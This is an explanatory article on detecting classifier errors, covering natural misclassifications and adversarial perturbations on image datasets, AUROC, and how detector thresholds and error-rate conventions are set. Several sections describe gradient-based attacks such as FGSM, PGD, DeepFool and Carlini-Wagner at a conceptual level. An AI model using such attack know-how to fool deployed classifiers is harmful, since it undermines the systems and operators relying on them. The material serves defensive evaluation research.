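# Detecting natural classification errors and adversarial perturbations with one detector: the trade-offs

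## Classifiers, their errors and the detectors that watch them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and all make mistakes. Some are natural errors, in which the classifier gives the wrong class to an image that nobody has tampered with, perhaps because the object is half hidden or the handwriting is poor. Others are adversarial errors, caused by an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change someone makes to the image so that the classifier gets it wrong.

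A detector is a second program, usually much smaller than the classifier, that reads signals from it and accepts or rejects each of its predictions. Since about 2019, a few research groups have asked whether one detector can catch both natural errors and those caused by adversarial perturbations, and how many errors of one kind it must miss to catch more of the other.

### From pixels to a prediction

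The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. It passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a set of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. Activations of the layers between the input and the output are called hidden activations because users normally see only the network's output.

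The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits for an image $x$ as $Z(x)$ and the whole network as $F(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x))$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$F_c(x) = \frac{e^{Z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to class $c$, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Suppose a network that classifies only the digits 3, 7 and 9 outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1 for them. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the network predicts a 3 with 84% confidence. If the first logit were 5 instead of 4, the confidence would be 94%.

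That sensitivity makes the confidence hard to trust. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got predictions with an average confidence of 91%. On ordinary test images that their networks misclassified, the average confidence was 86% for handwritten digits, 80% for a ten-class set of small photographs and 66% for a similar set with a hundred classes. Correct predictions tend to have even higher confidence, which is why the maximum softmax probability can still serve as a detector.

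Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss function, which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the right class. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The gradient can also be computed for the pixels, with the weights fixed, to show which small changes to the image would raise the loss most. Attackers depend on these pixel gradients, and some detectors use gradients too.

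### One digit, two kinds of error

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary test digits. An unaltered 3 that the classifier labels 7 is a natural error. They then shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white, in the direction that made the classifier more likely to be wrong, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily. A 3 that the classifier labelled correctly before the shift but labels 7 after it is an adversarial error.

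For photographs, the change can be far smaller. In the best-known case, a network labels a picture of a panda a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example from the same work.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A single-layer classifier computes a weighted sum over $n$ pixels. If every pixel changes by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the sum the wrong way, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.25 per pixel moves the sum by 196 times the average weight size. Random noise has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced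 the term "adversarial examples" and compared them with random noise. A classifier still got about half the digits right under noise strong enough to leave them hardly readable, but none right under adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large.

Attacks can also fail to cause an error. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked all 50,000 validation images of a large photograph collection. At the weakest settings, their one-step attack only halved the network's accuracy, so the network still classified many attacked images correctly. These images contain a perturbation but no error, and a test has to count them separately from successful attacks.

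### The attacks that recur

Tests of detectors commonly use five attacks. In their standard form, all five require full access to the classifier, including its gradients. Three try to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible within a fixed limit, usually on how much any one pixel may change. The other two look for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step and moves almost every pixel by the same amount, which is a fairly coarse change. BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps and produces finer changes that fool the network more often. PGD (projected gradient descent) also takes many steps, but it starts from a random point within the budget and continues until the loss levels off. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*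 (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this version standard. BIM and PGD keep raising the loss after the label has changed, so they often end in an error that the network makes with very high confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack that produces an image just across the border between two classes. In the paper's example, the network's label changes from whale to turtle, and on the smaller datasets the average change to the image was roughly a fifth the size of FGSM's. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes a very small change that causes the network to assign the image to a wrong class of the attacker's choice. It has an optional confidence setting. At zero, the wrong class's logit only has to match or exceed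 the others, while at a higher value it must lead them by that margin. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) raised the setting from 0 to 8 on ImageNet photographs, and the perturbation hardly grew.

Two attacks on the same photograph can have opposite effects on the softmax probabilities. DeepFool may leave the network with low confidence in its prediction, as a hard natural image often does, while PGD may leave it more confident than it is on an easy natural image. A detection score for "adversarial errors" therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack produced them and with what settings.

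### What a detector reads

A detector computes a score for each input (here a higher score means more suspect) and rejects the prediction if the score exceeds a threshold. What happens after a rejection depends on the application. Hendrycks and Gimpel imagine a medical classifier that passes difficult cases to a person. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, imagine a drone that returns to base, and an online service that identifies and blocks customers who send it attacks.

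Some detectors use only the network's outputs, meaning its prediction, softmax probabilities or logits. The detector of Bahat and colleagues is of this type. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so an operator can add it to a trained network without retraining the network or accessing its internals.

Other detectors use the network's internal signals. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) combine the last hidden layer's activations with the sorted softmax probabilities and train a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, on the result. *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors* (2020) attaches small classifiers to a few selected hidden layers and looks for disagreement among them. GraN, one of the detectors in the survey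 *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), measures the size of the gradient at each layer and passes these sizes to a classifier.

Internal signals carry more information, but they tie the detector to one network. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that when the underlying network changes, the number and distribution of the values a detector receives may change too. In Gorbett and Blanchard's three networks, the last hidden layer has 2,048 values in two and 128 in the third, so a detector built for one of the larger networks could not accept input from the smaller one. The maximum softmax probability, by contrast, is a single number between 0 and 1 for any network.

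### ROC curves and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks misclassified 4.96% of its test images, so a detector that accepted every prediction would have been right 95% of the time without catching any errors. Researchers therefore usually evaluate detectors across all possible thresholds.

Take five correct predictions with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and five errors with scores of 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and also rejects more correct predictions:

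| Threshold | Correct predictions rejected (false alarm rate) | Errors rejected | Errors accepted (miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.38 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.12 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of errors rejected against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. AUROC is the area under that curve. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct prediction, which makes it easy to work out by hand. The five errors and five correct predictions here form 25 pairs. The error at 0.15 scores higher than two of the correct predictions, the errors at 0.40 and 0.55 score higher than four each, and the top two errors score higher than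 all five. The error therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

If the two highest-scoring errors are adversarial and the other three are natural, the AUROC is 1 for the adversarial errors and 10 out of 15, or 0.67, for the natural ones. The pooled figure of 0.80 matches neither, and it would change with the mix of errors in the test.

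AUROC also does not depend on how rare errors are. At a threshold of 0.38, the toy detector catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 20% of right answers. On 10,000 images with Hendrycks and Gimpel's 4.96% error rate, it would reject about 1,900 right answers to catch about 400 wrong ones. An operator has to choose one threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC may not have an acceptable one.

### The datasets

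Six collections of labelled images supply most of the tests.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and numbers, with 100 classes |
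| Tiny ImageNet | A 200-class subset of ImageNet, cut down to 64 by 64 pixels |
| ImageNet | Photographs of varied size in 1,000 classes |

The small datasets are old but still used. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for a much newer kind of network, one trained on images and text together. Its datasets include CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, its attacks include PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and it reports results as AUROC.

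### Why researchers studied the two kinds of error apart

Bahat and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the field had treated natural and adversarial errors "as two separate problems". Researchers developed new defences against adversarial errors, and modified attacks defeated each one. They accepted natural errors as unavoidable and responded mainly by building more accurate classifiers. Even researchers who worked on both kinds of error kept them separate. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, mention in a footnote that they deal with adversarial detection in a different paper.

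This was sensible because an attacker can study a detector and adapt to it, which doesn't happen with natural errors such as those caused by blur. For this reason, Bahat and colleagues kept their adversarial detector simple, to give an attacker little to exploit, and used a more elaborate trained detector only for natural errors.

The test data also helped keep the two kinds of error separate. A good classifier makes few natural errors (Gorbett and Blanchard's CIFAR-10 network made only 475 on its test set), whereas an attack can produce thousands. Researchers also usually start an attack from images that the classifier gets right, so the two kinds of error come from different images. Scoring rules then reinforced the separation. In the survey by Aldahdooh and colleagues, a false positive is any clean image that the detector flags, even if the classifier mislabelled it. An adversarial detector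 that also caught natural errors would therefore have scored worse.

Researchers still study natural errors and adversarial perturbations separately, and their terms can mislead. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a severe drop in performance for every method it tests under what it calls a "natural adversary". These images are unmodified photographs that happen to be hard to classify, so a wrong label on one of them is a natural error if a correct label exists.

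## What should be detected, and what counts as one detector

An error detector should reject any input that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not someone perturbed it, while a tampering detector should reject any perturbed input, even if the classifier gets it right. The two aims conflict on clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong and on perturbed inputs that it gets right.

How often they conflict depends on the classifier. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained adversarially, on attacked images paired with their correct labels. The ordinary network classified 95.36% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.22% under a ten-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained network classified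 82.67% of clean images correctly and 53.58% under the same attack. The table applies these rates to 10,000 clean images and 10,000 attacked ones.

| Input | Prediction | Error detector should | Tampering detector should | Images, ordinary network | Images, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | Accept | Accept | 9,536 | 8,267 |
| Clean | Wrong | Reject | Accept | 464 | 1,733 |
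| Perturbed | Right | Accept | Reject | 22 | 5,358 |
| Perturbed | Wrong | Reject | Reject | 9,978 | 4,642 |

The aims conflict on 486 of the 20,000 images (2.4%) with the ordinary network, so a researcher could confuse them without much harm. They conflict on 7,091 images (35%) with the adversarially trained network, where a perfect tampering detector would reject 5,358 correct predictions and accept 1,733 wrong ones.

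The network would have misclassified some of the images in the bottom row even without an attack. There are at most 1,733 of these among the 4,642, so the attack caused at least 2,909 errors. To avoid this ambiguity, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, count an attacked image only if the network classified the original correctly and the attack changed the label.

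### The argument for rejecting errors

Pang and colleagues argue that a detector should reject inputs that the classifier will get wrong. They say earlier work treated "attacked" and "misclassified" as the same thing by default. That was reasonable for ordinary networks, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classify more than half of attacked images correctly. Their argument holds only if a correct classification of an attacked image is useful, which depends on the application.

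They also describe an ideal error detector. It replaces the usual confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the predicted class, with the true confidence, which is the probability it gives to the correct class. When the usual confidence is above 1/2 and the prediction is right, the two are equal, so the true confidence is also above 1/2. If the prediction is wrong, the true confidence must be below 1/2 because the probabilities sum to 1. For these inputs, a threshold of 1/2 on the true confidence therefore separates all right predictions from wrong ones. The proof doesn't depend on what caused the error, so it covers natural and adversarial errors alike.

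Computing the true confidence requires the correct label, which isn't available in practice, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate the true confidence. This network outputs a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the usual confidence and should be small when the prediction is wrong.

The trained estimate falls far short of the true confidence. On the adversarially trained network, with at most 5% of correct predictions rejected, the true confidence would raise accuracy on the accepted attacked images from 53.58% to 88.75%, while the usual confidence raises it to only 57.23%. In a separate test with a 100-step attack, the trained estimate reached 58.21%, against 57.30% for the usual confidence. The trained estimate's AUROC was 0.861 on clean images and 0.776 on attacked ones. The case for aiming at errors is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence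 that this detector can find them.

Researchers have had the same dispute about out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it discards. In its experiments, very good scores for spotting unusual inputs could give a false impression of safety, and they did not identify the monitor that caught errors best. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) adds that "out of distribution" is ambiguous, and that a competent monitor should also handle errors on ordinary data.

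Some newer systems adopt this aim from the start. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) describes a "mentor" network that predicts whether another network's output is correct on familiar, unfamiliar and attacked inputs. The method in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a classifier to accept a fixed share of attacked inputs and make as few errors as possible on those it accepts.

### The argument for detecting tampering

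A failed attack is still evidence of an attacker. Xu and colleagues make this point about malware detection, where an attacker can keep trying and may need only one malicious file to get through. An operator who notices the failed attempts can act before one succeeds. On this view, a detector should flag a perturbed input even when the classifier labels it correctly.

Feature squeezing compares the network's prediction on an image with its prediction on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours. A large difference suggests an attack. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the legitimate images used for tuning exceeded it. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 84.53% of successful attacks, 22.22% of failed ones and 4.93% of legitimate images. The 22.22% figure is rough, because the paper's percentages fit a test with only nine failed attacks, two of them flagged.

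Even so, the gap between 85% and 22% makes sense. When an attack fails, the predictions on the original and simplified images tend to stay close, so the detector has little difference to detect. It mostly found errors, although Xu and colleagues designed it to find tampering.

The detector could still give some early warning. If the 22% figure were accurate and alarms were independent, ten failed attempts would set off at least one alarm about 92% of the time. Ten legitimate images would also do so about 40% of the time, so the operator would have to consider how often a customer triggers alarms rather than react to a single one.

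Pure tampering detection is still an active research task. In *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), the test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the detector has to tell them apart. The threshold is set using only clean images, with a target of flagging 2% of them.

Failed attacks make detectors awkward to score. Xu and colleagues left them out of their AUROC because they thought the correct output was unclear. The evaluation method in *MEAD* (2022) discards them altogether. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had already objected that a standard ROC curve doesn't reward a system for resisting an attack.

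A detector can even benefit from a classifier that has little resistance to attacks. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) flags an attack when different measures of similarity give different classes. A version with three measures caught 94% of attacks on a Tiny ImageNet model. Li and Shoukry explain that the attack had made the predictions from all three measures close to random, so they often disagreed, which led to the high detection rate.

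*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) scores the classifier and detector together. An attacked image counts as a success if the classifier gets it right or the detector catches the mistake. One adversarially trained classifier got 55.88% of attacked images right, and adding the detector raised the combined score to 83.08%, which means the detector caught about 62% of the classifier's mistakes. Its overall detection rate was higher, at 73%, because that figure also includes alarms on attacked images the classifier got right, which don't add to the combined score.

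A test of a detector meant to catch both natural and adversarial errors should measure whether it rejects wrong predictions. A security team may well want to detect tampering, but that can't be this detector's aim, because natural errors occur on clean inputs and a perfect tampering detector would accept all of them.

### What a rejection costs

Neither aim sets a penalty for rejecting an input that the classifier would have classified correctly. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong prediction, 0 to a right one and a fixed $c$ to any rejection. If a prediction has probability $p$ of being wrong, accepting it gives an expected loss of $p$, so rejecting it is better when $p > c$. With $c = 0.2$, the detector should reject any prediction with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The loss doesn't depend on whether someone perturbed the input, or by how much.

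Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, think the penalty for rejecting a perturbed input should depend on the size of the perturbation. Earlier studies of attacks with a rejection option typically applied no penalty, however small the change. Chen and colleagues assume that a classifier can often get slightly perturbed images right, so rejecting them is wasteful, while a large perturbation may leave rejection as the best option. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, it may not know how to react, and a person may have to step in.

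They therefore make the cost of a rejection fall, or at least not rise, as the perturbation grows. In one version the cost is

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

where $r$ is the size of the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the largest size the test allows and $t$ sets how quickly the cost falls. With $t = 2$, rejecting a clean image costs 1, rejecting one perturbed by half the limit costs 0.25, and rejecting one at the limit costs nothing. A simpler version charges the full cost up to some fraction of the limit and nothing beyond it.

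This changes how well some detectors score. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST images. Under perturbations of up to 0.4 of the range between black and white, its loss was 0.245 when the only rejections penalized were those of clean images. But for 99.30% of the test images, CCAT would reject some perturbation no larger than 0.02. When rejections of perturbations up to that size were also fully penalized, its loss rose to 0.994, out of a maximum of 1. The loss of Chen and colleagues' own defence, which rejects an input if a search nearby finds a different prediction, rose from 0.096 to 0.097.

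The scheme has a weakness if the goal is to catch both kinds of error. A clean image that the classifier gets wrong incurs a loss of 1 whether the system accepts or rejects it. Catching a natural error therefore doesn't reduce the loss, even though Chen and colleagues themselves call it reasonable to reject such images. Catching an adversarial error caused by a very small change reduces the loss only slightly. For a change a tenth the size of the limit, with $t = 2$, the loss is 0.81 if the system rejects the image and 1 if it accepts the error. Such a small reduction makes sense if the classifier could have learned to get the image right. But for an operator with a fixed classifier that gets it wrong, the rejection is worth much more than 0.19.

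### Four meanings of "one detector"

Even if the aim is to catch both kinds of error, the claim that one detector does so can mean four different things.

The weakest claim is that the same recipe works for both natural errors and adversarial perturbations. Feature squeezing is a recipe because its user has to choose how to simplify the image. On MNIST, reducing the image to pure black and white, with a threshold of 0.0005, worked well against attacks that change many pixels slightly. Smoothing over 3×3 blocks of pixels, with a threshold of 0.0390, worked best against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. A user who switched between these settings would be running two detectors. Xu and colleagues also tried a combined version, which applies one threshold to the higher of two filters' scores. It caught 98% of successful attacks overall, but it caught only about 94% for one attack, compared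 with 100% for the best single filter.

A method has a somewhat stronger claim to being one detector if it keeps the same features and retrains only the weights for each kind of error. The Deep Mahalanobis Detector, one of the rivals that Capelli and colleagues tested, measures how far a network's activations at each layer lie from those typical of each class, and combines the layers' scores with a logistic regression. Capelli and colleagues trained the regression separately for each test, using natural errors for one and the relevant attack for each of the others. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 for PGD and 0.56 for natural errors. GraN, the gradient detector, is also trained separately for each kind of error.

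The threshold can also change while the weights stay the same. In the earlier toy example, if the two highest-scoring errors are adversarial, a threshold of 0.65 catches both with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.38 catches two of the three natural errors with a false alarm rate of 20%. A paper could truthfully report both results, but an operator has to use one threshold for all inputs, because the type of error isn't known in advance. At 0.65 the detector misses every natural error, and at 0.38 the operator has to accept the 20% false alarm rate. Reporting a separate AUROC for each type of error doesn't settle which threshold to use.

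A detector is fully shared only if it uses the same weights and the same threshold for natural errors and adversarial inputs. Capelli and colleagues test their method, MACS, this way. MACS compares the pattern of activations across layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class, and it needs no examples of errors for training. They set one threshold using ordinary images and apply it without knowing what kind of input will arrive. The linear support vector machine in *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) also has a single set of weights, trained on all kinds of error together.

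### Why retraining the weights leaves the question open

If a detector does well on natural errors with one set of weights and on adversarial errors with another, its features hold information about both kinds of error. But a single set of weights may not be able to use all of that information.

Suppose a detector's only input is the classifier's confidence, to which it applies one learned weight. Confidence is about 0.95 for correct predictions, 0.70 for natural errors and 0.999 for errors caused by PGD. Training on natural errors produces a weight that flags low confidence, while training on PGD errors produces one that flags high confidence. Each detector gets an AUROC of 1 on the kind of error it was trained on, but any weight that gives 1 for one kind gives 0 for the other. More features or a curved boundary might solve the problem, but only a test that uses the same weights for both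 kinds of error can show whether they do.

Real detectors can fail almost this badly. Capelli and colleagues trained the Mahalanobis detector on the vision transformer to tell ordinary images from photographs of places, which it did with an AUROC of 0.99. When they trained it on house numbers instead and tested it on the places, the AUROC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Both sets contain unfamiliar images rather than natural or adversarial errors, but the results show how much a detector's performance can depend on its training examples.

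Switching between attacks reduced performance less. With weights trained on the other three attacks in the test, the same detector kept its AUROC of 0.98 for PGD on the transformer, and its largest drop in AUROC on either network was 0.11. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also reports strong results on other attacks for a detector trained only on PGD, although its main test uses a new detector trained for each attack. These results make it plausible that one set of weights can cover several attacks, but they provide little evidence about natural errors, which can differ from PGD errors more than one attack differs from another.

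An operator could run both sets of weights and reject an input if either flags it. That is a system of two specialised detectors, and it has the false alarms of both. If each rejects 5% of correct predictions, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

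## Setting the threshold at a fixed false negative rate

An operator can't choose both of a detector's error rates, so the usual approach is to fix one and accept the resulting value of the other. Papers often fix the false negative rate at 5% or, equivalently, the true positive rate at 95%. A false negative is a member of the positive class that the detector labels negative, but researchers disagree about which class is positive. A 5% false negative rate therefore means that the detector accepts 5% of the classifier's errors if errors are the positive class, or that it rejects 5% of the correct predictions if those are the positive class.

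### Which class is positive

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) count errors as positive and note that other work does the reverse. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) count familiar images as positive and unfamiliar ones as negative. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) train a detector to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, so correct predictions are their positive class.

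| Reported figure | Meaning if errors are positive | Meaning if correct predictions are positive |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| False positive rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | False alarm rate when the miss rate is 5% | Miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5% |
| False negative rate at 95% true negative rate | Miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5% | False alarm rate when the miss rate is 5% |

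Two papers can report the same quantity under names that look like opposites. Dang and colleagues call it the false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate, while Aigrain and Detyniecki call it the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

The most reliable way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check how it defines the positive class. If it gives no definition, the positive class is usually the one labeled 1. If the researchers set the threshold by fixing the true positive rate on correctly classified inputs alone, then correct predictions must be the positive class. AUROC doesn't show which convention a paper uses, because it stays the same when the classes swap roles and the scores change sign.

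Aigrain and Detyniecki report a false positive rate of 75.4% for natural errors on CIFAR-10. This means that their detector missed about three quarters of the errors, not that it rejected three quarters of the correct predictions.

### Fixing the false alarm rate

Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of errors. The operator runs the classifier on labelled images that were not used in training and keeps the ones it classifies correctly. The detector scores these images, and the operator sets the threshold at the value that 5% of the scores exceed. With 10,000 correct predictions, that is the 9,500th lowest score. The operator then keeps this threshold fixed and measures the miss rate on natural errors and, separately, on adversarial ones.

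Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for correct predictions, 1.4 for natural errors and 2.8 for adversarial errors, which gives an AUROC of 0.84 for natural errors and 0.98 for adversarial ones. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, the three rates at a threshold $t$ are

$$\text{false alarms} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{natural misses} = \Phi(t - 1.4), \qquad \text{adversarial misses} = \Phi(t - 2.8)$$

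The threshold is 1.645 because 5% of correct predictions score above it. At this threshold, the detector catches 88% of adversarial errors but only 40% of natural ones. It accepts most natural errors even though the AUROC is 0.84.

The 5% rule that Xu and colleagues used for feature squeezing works similarly. A common alternative is to pick the threshold with the highest accuracy on a set of clean and attacked images. They decided against it because real traffic is mostly benign, and a detector with high accuracy on a balanced set could still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Their threshold also doesn't depend on which attacks they had.

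Their rule, however, uses legitimate images whether or not the classifier gets them right. Leaving natural errors in the validation set raises the threshold. In the worked example, if the classifier got 5% of clean images wrong, the threshold would be about 1.81 instead of 1.645, and the detector would catch 34% of natural errors instead of 40%. If it got 32% wrong, as the ImageNet network of Xu and colleagues did, the threshold would rise to about 2.47 and the detector would catch only 14%. An operator who wants to catch natural errors should therefore set the threshold using only correctly classified images.

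### Fixing the miss rate

If missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, an operator may prefer to fix the miss rate. This requires a sample of errors. The operator runs the detector on the sample and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores exceed, then measures the false alarm rate on correct predictions. For natural errors, the sample has to consist of labelled images that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial errors have to be generated using a particular attack and settings, so the threshold is specific to that attack.

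In the worked example, the two kinds of error lead to very different thresholds:

| What the operator fixes | Threshold | False alarm rate | Natural errors missed | Adversarial errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 1.645 | 5% | 60% | 12% |
| 5% misses on adversarial errors | 1.155 | 12% | 40% | 5% |
| 5% misses on natural errors | −0.245 | 60% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5% misses on a pool, 90% of it adversarial | 0.825 | 20% | 28% | 2% |

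To miss only 5% of natural errors, the detector has to reject 60% of correct predictions, which few operators could accept. The last row shows the risk of pooling natural errors with adversarial perturbations, since the detector misses only 5% overall but 28% of natural errors.

The figures of 60% and 12% each appear under both procedures because the distributions in this example have the same spread. The distributions of real scores rarely do. If natural errors had a standard deviation of 2, a 5% false alarm rate would give a 55% miss rate, but a 5% miss rate would give a 97% false alarm rate. A reader therefore needs the whole ROC curve to convert a result from one convention to the other.

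### How many errors the estimate needs

Each rate comes from a limited sample. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the sample has $n$ errors, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Gorbett and Blanchard's CIFAR-10 network made 475 natural errors on its test set. For a sample of that size and a miss rate of 5%, the standard error is one percentage point, so a measured 5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 7%. If an operator sets the threshold on half the errors and tests it on the other half, the standard error in each half is 1.4 points.

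Uncertainty about the threshold makes the false alarm rate uncertain too. In the worked example, a threshold set from 475 natural errors has a standard error of about 0.1, which moves the false alarm rate by about 4 points either side of 60%. The same test set has 9,525 correct predictions, which an operator could use to fix a 5% false alarm rate with a standard error of about 0.2 points. This greater precision is a good practical reason to fix the false alarm rate rather than the miss rate on natural errors.

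A researcher can always generate more adversarial errors, but thousands of images from one attack only improve the estimate for that attack.

### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common errors are, unlike AUROC, the false alarm rate and the miss rate. If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 clean inputs wrong, a threshold of 1.645 makes the detector in the worked example reject 475 of the 9,500 correct predictions and about 200 of the 500 errors, so 30% of its alarms are correct. With a more accurate classifier that gets only 1% wrong, the same detector raises 495 false alarms and about 40 correct ones, and the share drops to 8%.

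Fixing the miss rate on natural errors at 5% doesn't solve this. With 500 errors among the 10,000 inputs, the detector would catch 475 but also reject almost 5,700 correct predictions.

Attacks may be even rarer. If 10 of the 10,000 inputs are adversarial errors, the detector catches about 9 of them at the 1.645 threshold. It also flags the 200 natural errors and 475 correct predictions, so someone looking for attacks would have to check nearly 700 alarms to find those 9.

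For this reason, some recent work aims for much lower false alarm rates. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) sets a target of 0.1% for a detector attached to CLIP, a network trained on images and text together. The detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best rival detector caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. Wan and Yang count every alarm on a normal image as false, even if CLIP mislabels the image, and they report no detection rate for natural errors.

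A target this strict is likely to hurt detection of natural errors most. In the worked example, a 0.1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of 3.09. The detector would then catch 39% of adversarial errors and under 5% of natural ones, although the AUROCs are unchanged.

### When the test images differ from the validation images

The false alarm rate on new images may differ from the nominal rate an operator sets on validation images. Feature squeezing stayed within its nominal 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Xu and colleagues measured a rate of 8.33% on ImageNet. They set the threshold on about 450 legitimate ImageNet images and tested it on about as many. With samples that small, chance could explain a gap of one or two percentage points, but it would rarely produce a gap of 3.33.

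In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested their detector, PASA, which adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits change and how much a map of each pixel's contribution to the prediction changes. They used clean images to set thresholds for nominal false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, then measured the actual rates on test images for PASA and four other detectors. PASA did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, another noise-based detector had the lowest rates overall, but PASA did better than two of the other detectors.

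Bhusal and colleagues found that MagNet's high detection rates came with many false alarms. On one CIFAR-10 network, at one PGD attack strength, MagNet caught 31.6% of attacks at a nominal false alarm rate of 5% and all of them at 10%. Such figures are little help in judging which detector is better without the actual false alarm rates.

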